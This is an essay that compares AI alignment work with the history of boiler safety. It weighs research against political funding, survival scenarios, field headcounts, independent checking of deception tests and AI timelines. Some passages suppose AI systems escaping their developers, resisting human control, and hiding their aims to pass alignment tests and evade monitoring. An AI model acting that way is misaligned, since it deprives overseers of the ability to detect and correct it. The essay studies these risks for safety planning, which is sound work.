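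The essay describes two ways this could happen. Methods that worked on one model might fail on a more capable successor, which could escape before its developers can adjust the methods. Or a company might know exactly what to do but skip it because a competitor is close behind. Even if alignment is easy and present methods carry over to superintelligence, the essay puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10%, though this figure is a guess.

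Several readers replied that a problem that allows only one attempt doesn't belong at the steam-engine mark, because they take a "steam-engine world" to be one where people can keep learning from failures. Olah may have meant that, but this reading makes the person-year estimates much less useful, because a small amount of work could still be very hard to do in the right order. One of these readers also objected that new faults don't have to appear at every step just because they could. Neither objection affects the story about the rushed company, which assumes that the technical work is easy.

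### What made boilers safer

The history of boilers shows how much science, engineering and law each improved safety in one industry. Eighteenth-century British boilers rarely burst, because they rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch. From the early nineteenth century, engineers used pressures above 30 pounds. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives the recorded results for land boilers, though the early figures are probably too low.

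| Decade | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1800s | 2 | 3 |
| 1820s | 13 | 28 |
| 1840s | 104 | 209 |
| 1860s | 483 | 710 |

Physicists were working out thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, during the same period, but this didn't stop boiler explosions. Leveson writes in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that engineers soon knew a great deal about how steam behaved in the cylinder but little about how pressure built up in the boiler, what corrosion did to it or why it burst. Attempts to add safety devices failed for that reason. People didn't understand boilers well enough to bring accident rates down quickly until well after the middle of the century.

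Some of the missing knowledge about why steamboat boilers exploded came from experiments. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, the US government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its team blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen, and showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. But the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and people on the rivers kept arguing about the causes. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a new report that included long extracts from the Institute's.

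Safety valves were already common, but Bartrip records that British workers often put bricks on them to raise the pressure. A factory inspector doubted that one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at, and knew of a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

From about 1870, deaths fell even though the number of boilers was rising fast. Bartrip finds this hard to explain. The most important cause may have been mild steel, which is stronger than wrought iron and began to replace it in 1865. Makers also found better ways to join the plates, and workers may have become better trained.

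Inspection contributed less than it could have, because it was voluntary. The engineer William Fairbairn set up an inspection association in Manchester in 1855, partly to remove the case for government inspectors. By 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than a fifth of the country's boilers, and probably the best-kept ones. An inspector who found a dangerous boiler could cancel the owner's insurance but couldn't shut it down. The inspection companies then lobbied against bills to make inspection compulsory. By the time Parliament acted, in 1882, the worst period of explosions had passed, and the law provided only for inquiries after an explosion.

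A stronger American law did more. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) covers steamboats on the western rivers between 1825 and 1860. Explosions per person-mile were already falling, thanks to better equipment and perhaps clearer ownership. An 1838 law had no detectable effect. Its inspectors had no standards to apply and depended on fees from the owners they inspected. In 1852 Congress required a yearly test at one and a half times working pressure, a locked safety valve and licensed engineers. The next year there were 2.2 explosions per billion person-miles, compared with the 9.5 that Langlois and colleagues would have expected from the earlier trend.

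Some of that fall may have come from a new pump that kept boilers full while a boat was docked, since the pump spread just before the law. Langlois and colleagues also suggest that the government's research may have saved more lives than its rules, though their statistics don't test this. Some steamboat owners had asked for licensing, and Langlois and colleagues think one reason may have been that it stopped competitors from saving money by hiring unqualified engineers. A shared rule could help AI companies in the same way.

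The law protected people only from the boilers it covered. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) reports that 170 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had the most explosions, with 47.

Boiler explosions were partly a scientific problem, but the most helpful research was a narrow study of why boilers burst. Better steel could reduce deaths without a law, and a strict law could reduce them further once inspectors had a test that worked. Engineers could also learn from hundreds of explosions, and none of these destroyed the industry or killed the people investigating it.

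### Dividing effort between research and politics

Suppose a foundation has one grant to give and must choose between technical and political work. It thinks technical work has a 30% chance of success and political work a 50% chance, and that success at one doesn't affect the other. The grant would raise either chance by 10 percentage points. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| What a good outcome requires | Chance now | After the technical grant | After the political grant |
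|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of success | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Either kind of success | 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 | 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72 |

If a good outcome requires both, the foundation should strengthen whichever is less likely to succeed, because if that one fails, success in the other is wasted. If either is enough, it should back the one that is more likely to succeed. Two foundations could therefore agree on how likely each is to succeed and still fund different people, because they disagree about whether both are needed.

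Which row applies depends on what success means. A lasting worldwide halt would by itself prevent a takeover by superintelligence. A law requiring companies to use proven safeguards would need someone to invent them. A safety method that also made products better might spread without a law, but one that delayed a company by six months probably wouldn't.

Many people want an agreement mainly to gain time for research, a case that neither row covers. Suppose technical work has a 20% chance of success without an agreement and a 60% chance with one, and an agreement has a 50% chance of happening. The overall chance of success is then 40%. Making an agreement 10 points more likely raises it to 44%, while making technical success 10 points more likely, with or without an agreement, raises it to 50%. Political work would therefore be the better investment only if the same money raised the chance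 of an agreement by more than 2.5 times as many points as it would raise the chance of technical success. That could easily be true if governments were close to agreeing or researchers were stuck.

### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI and assumes that any one of them would be enough. Each faces a different difficulty and calls for a different policy.

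| Why people survive | The main difficulty | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Abilities, talent and investment are all growing | Very little |
| Humanity bans the research | Every country would have to agree, though each wants the benefits | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy people | It may compete with people for resources and resist their control | Cooperate with AI, so that it is content to live alongside people |
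| People detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems require more reliable safeguards | Prevent accidents and monitor systems closely |

Some of these policies conflict. Good monitoring prevents accidents that might persuade governments to ban the research. Boiler laws often followed disasters. For example, the House of Representatives passed the 1838 law after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. This is a reason to have a bill ready in case an accident happens, while still trying to prevent one. Tight control could also make it harder to win a powerful AI system's cooperation, if the system minds being controlled.

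Alignment and monitoring could fail together, because a system that can hide its aims could pass alignment tests and then evade monitoring. A funder who relies on both should fund at least some work that would help if both failed, such as preparing to halt development.

### Who works on alignment now

*How hard a problem is alignment?* relies partly on headcounts by Stephen McAleese, who estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. By 2025 the estimates were about 600 and 500. The non-technical share rose from a quarter to almost half, so funders can no longer use a low headcount as grounds for assuming that politics is the neglected side.

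The totals are rough. They cover organisations known for AI safety, so they miss many university researchers, Chinese groups and people who work on safety without calling it that. They probably also include some people at broad policy institutes who spend little time on advanced AI. The essay's own estimate of person-years is meant to include part-time and less visible work, which is one reason it is so uncertain.

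Spending figures are even less complete. The $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to alignment-focused research leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff and computing. That sum would pay for those 1,100 people for about a year at $300,000 each, and it is less than a five-hundredth of what Apollo cost.

According to the essay, a lack of money limits the field more than a lack of applicants or mentors does. Applications to MATS, which trains new alignment researchers, rose from 460 for the summer of 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later. Others in the field think the main shortage is of senior researchers, since each can supervise only a few beginners. If they are right, a grant that lets one experienced physicist move into alignment may achieve more than funding ten places on a training course.

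People who hold the scientific view would recruit that physicist, along with philosophers and mathematicians, and give them years to work on questions that may lead nowhere. Those who hold the engineering view would recruit people who can design tests, secure computers and investigate failures. These people could eventually outnumber everyone else because, according to the essay, there is likely to be a long final stage of reducing small risks, and much of that work will be more like inspecting boilers than making discoveries. Those who hold the political view would recruit lawyers, diplomats, inspectors and organisers, and also people who would bear the risks. British trade unions, for example, repeatedly asked Parliament for competence tests for workers in charge of boilers. The unions said employers opposed the tests because they would have to pay higher wages.

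### Who should check the work

Dung gives a reason not to leave alignment research entirely to the companies that sell AI. Any test can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends partly on which mistake would be worse. Suppose a company can set its test for deception to flag 2% of honest models and miss 20% of deceptive ones, or to flag 20% and miss 2%. A false alarm delays the company's product, while a missed fault may harm strangers. The company therefore has a reason to choose the first setting, even if its staff are honest.

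Even a claim that training made a model more helpful depends on what counts as help. Some users prefer a short, pleasing answer to a longer one that would serve them better, so two researchers could disagree about whether the same ratings show improvement. Dung found that none of the abstracts of the experimental papers he discussed identified this kind of assumption as an ethical one. The sample is small, and he says it would take a full review to find out how common this omission is.

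Dung wants public scrutiny of these assumptions, and more power over the research for people without strong commercial interests. The history of boiler inspection supports the second proposal. In 1870, a parliamentary committee considered making inspection compulsory and recommended against it. At least 11 of its members had backgrounds in manufacturing or trade, and its chairman also sat on the committee of Fairbairn's inspection association.

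The same history suggests that public scrutiny works poorly without independent experts. For most of the century, inquest juries were the only official check on boiler explosions. Fairbairn complained that the jurors didn't understand boilers and nearly always returned a verdict of accidental death. Members of the public can say how many missed faults they would accept in exchange for fewer delays, but they need independent experts to tell them how many faults a test misses. Paying for those experts would be a better use of public money than consultations without them.

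### How much time there is

Estimates of the remaining work mean little without a deadline. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with research. The AI Futures Project then shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All of its forecasters now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

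Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are more cautious. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers tasks with checkable answers, so it can't settle this disagreement. The new forecasts also rest mainly on evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company, so they are less secure than they might seem from the forecasters' agreement.

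The deadline matters a great deal for recruitment. The essay assumes that alignment is about 10% complete and that the field grows by 20% a year, and asks what would happen if growth rose to 50%. If the field now does *R* person-years of work a year and has always grown by 20%, its work so far adds up to

*R* / ln 1.2 ≈ 5.5*R*.

Five years of growth at 50% would add

*R*(1.5<sup>5</sup> − 1) / ln 1.5 ≈ 16.3*R*,

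bringing the total to about four times what it is now, or 40% of the job. The same calculation works for other deadlines.

| Time left | Share complete if growth stays at 20% | Share complete if growth rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12% | 12% |
| 2 years | 14% | 16% |
| 5 years | 25% | 40% |
| 10 years | 62% | All of it, after about seven and a half years |

The calculation treats every person-year as equally useful and leaves out work by AI, which the essay supports only under close human supervision. Even so, it shows that hiring can do almost nothing to help meet a 2027 deadline. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast should spend money on gaining time, making AI's help trustworthy, or moving existing researchers to more important questions. Someone who expects ten more years should spend heavily on training people now, because the field would finish in time only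 at the faster rate. On that longer forecast, a student who begins a four-year doctorate in 2027 will be among the most useful people in the field, though the same student will be far too late if the shorter forecast is right.
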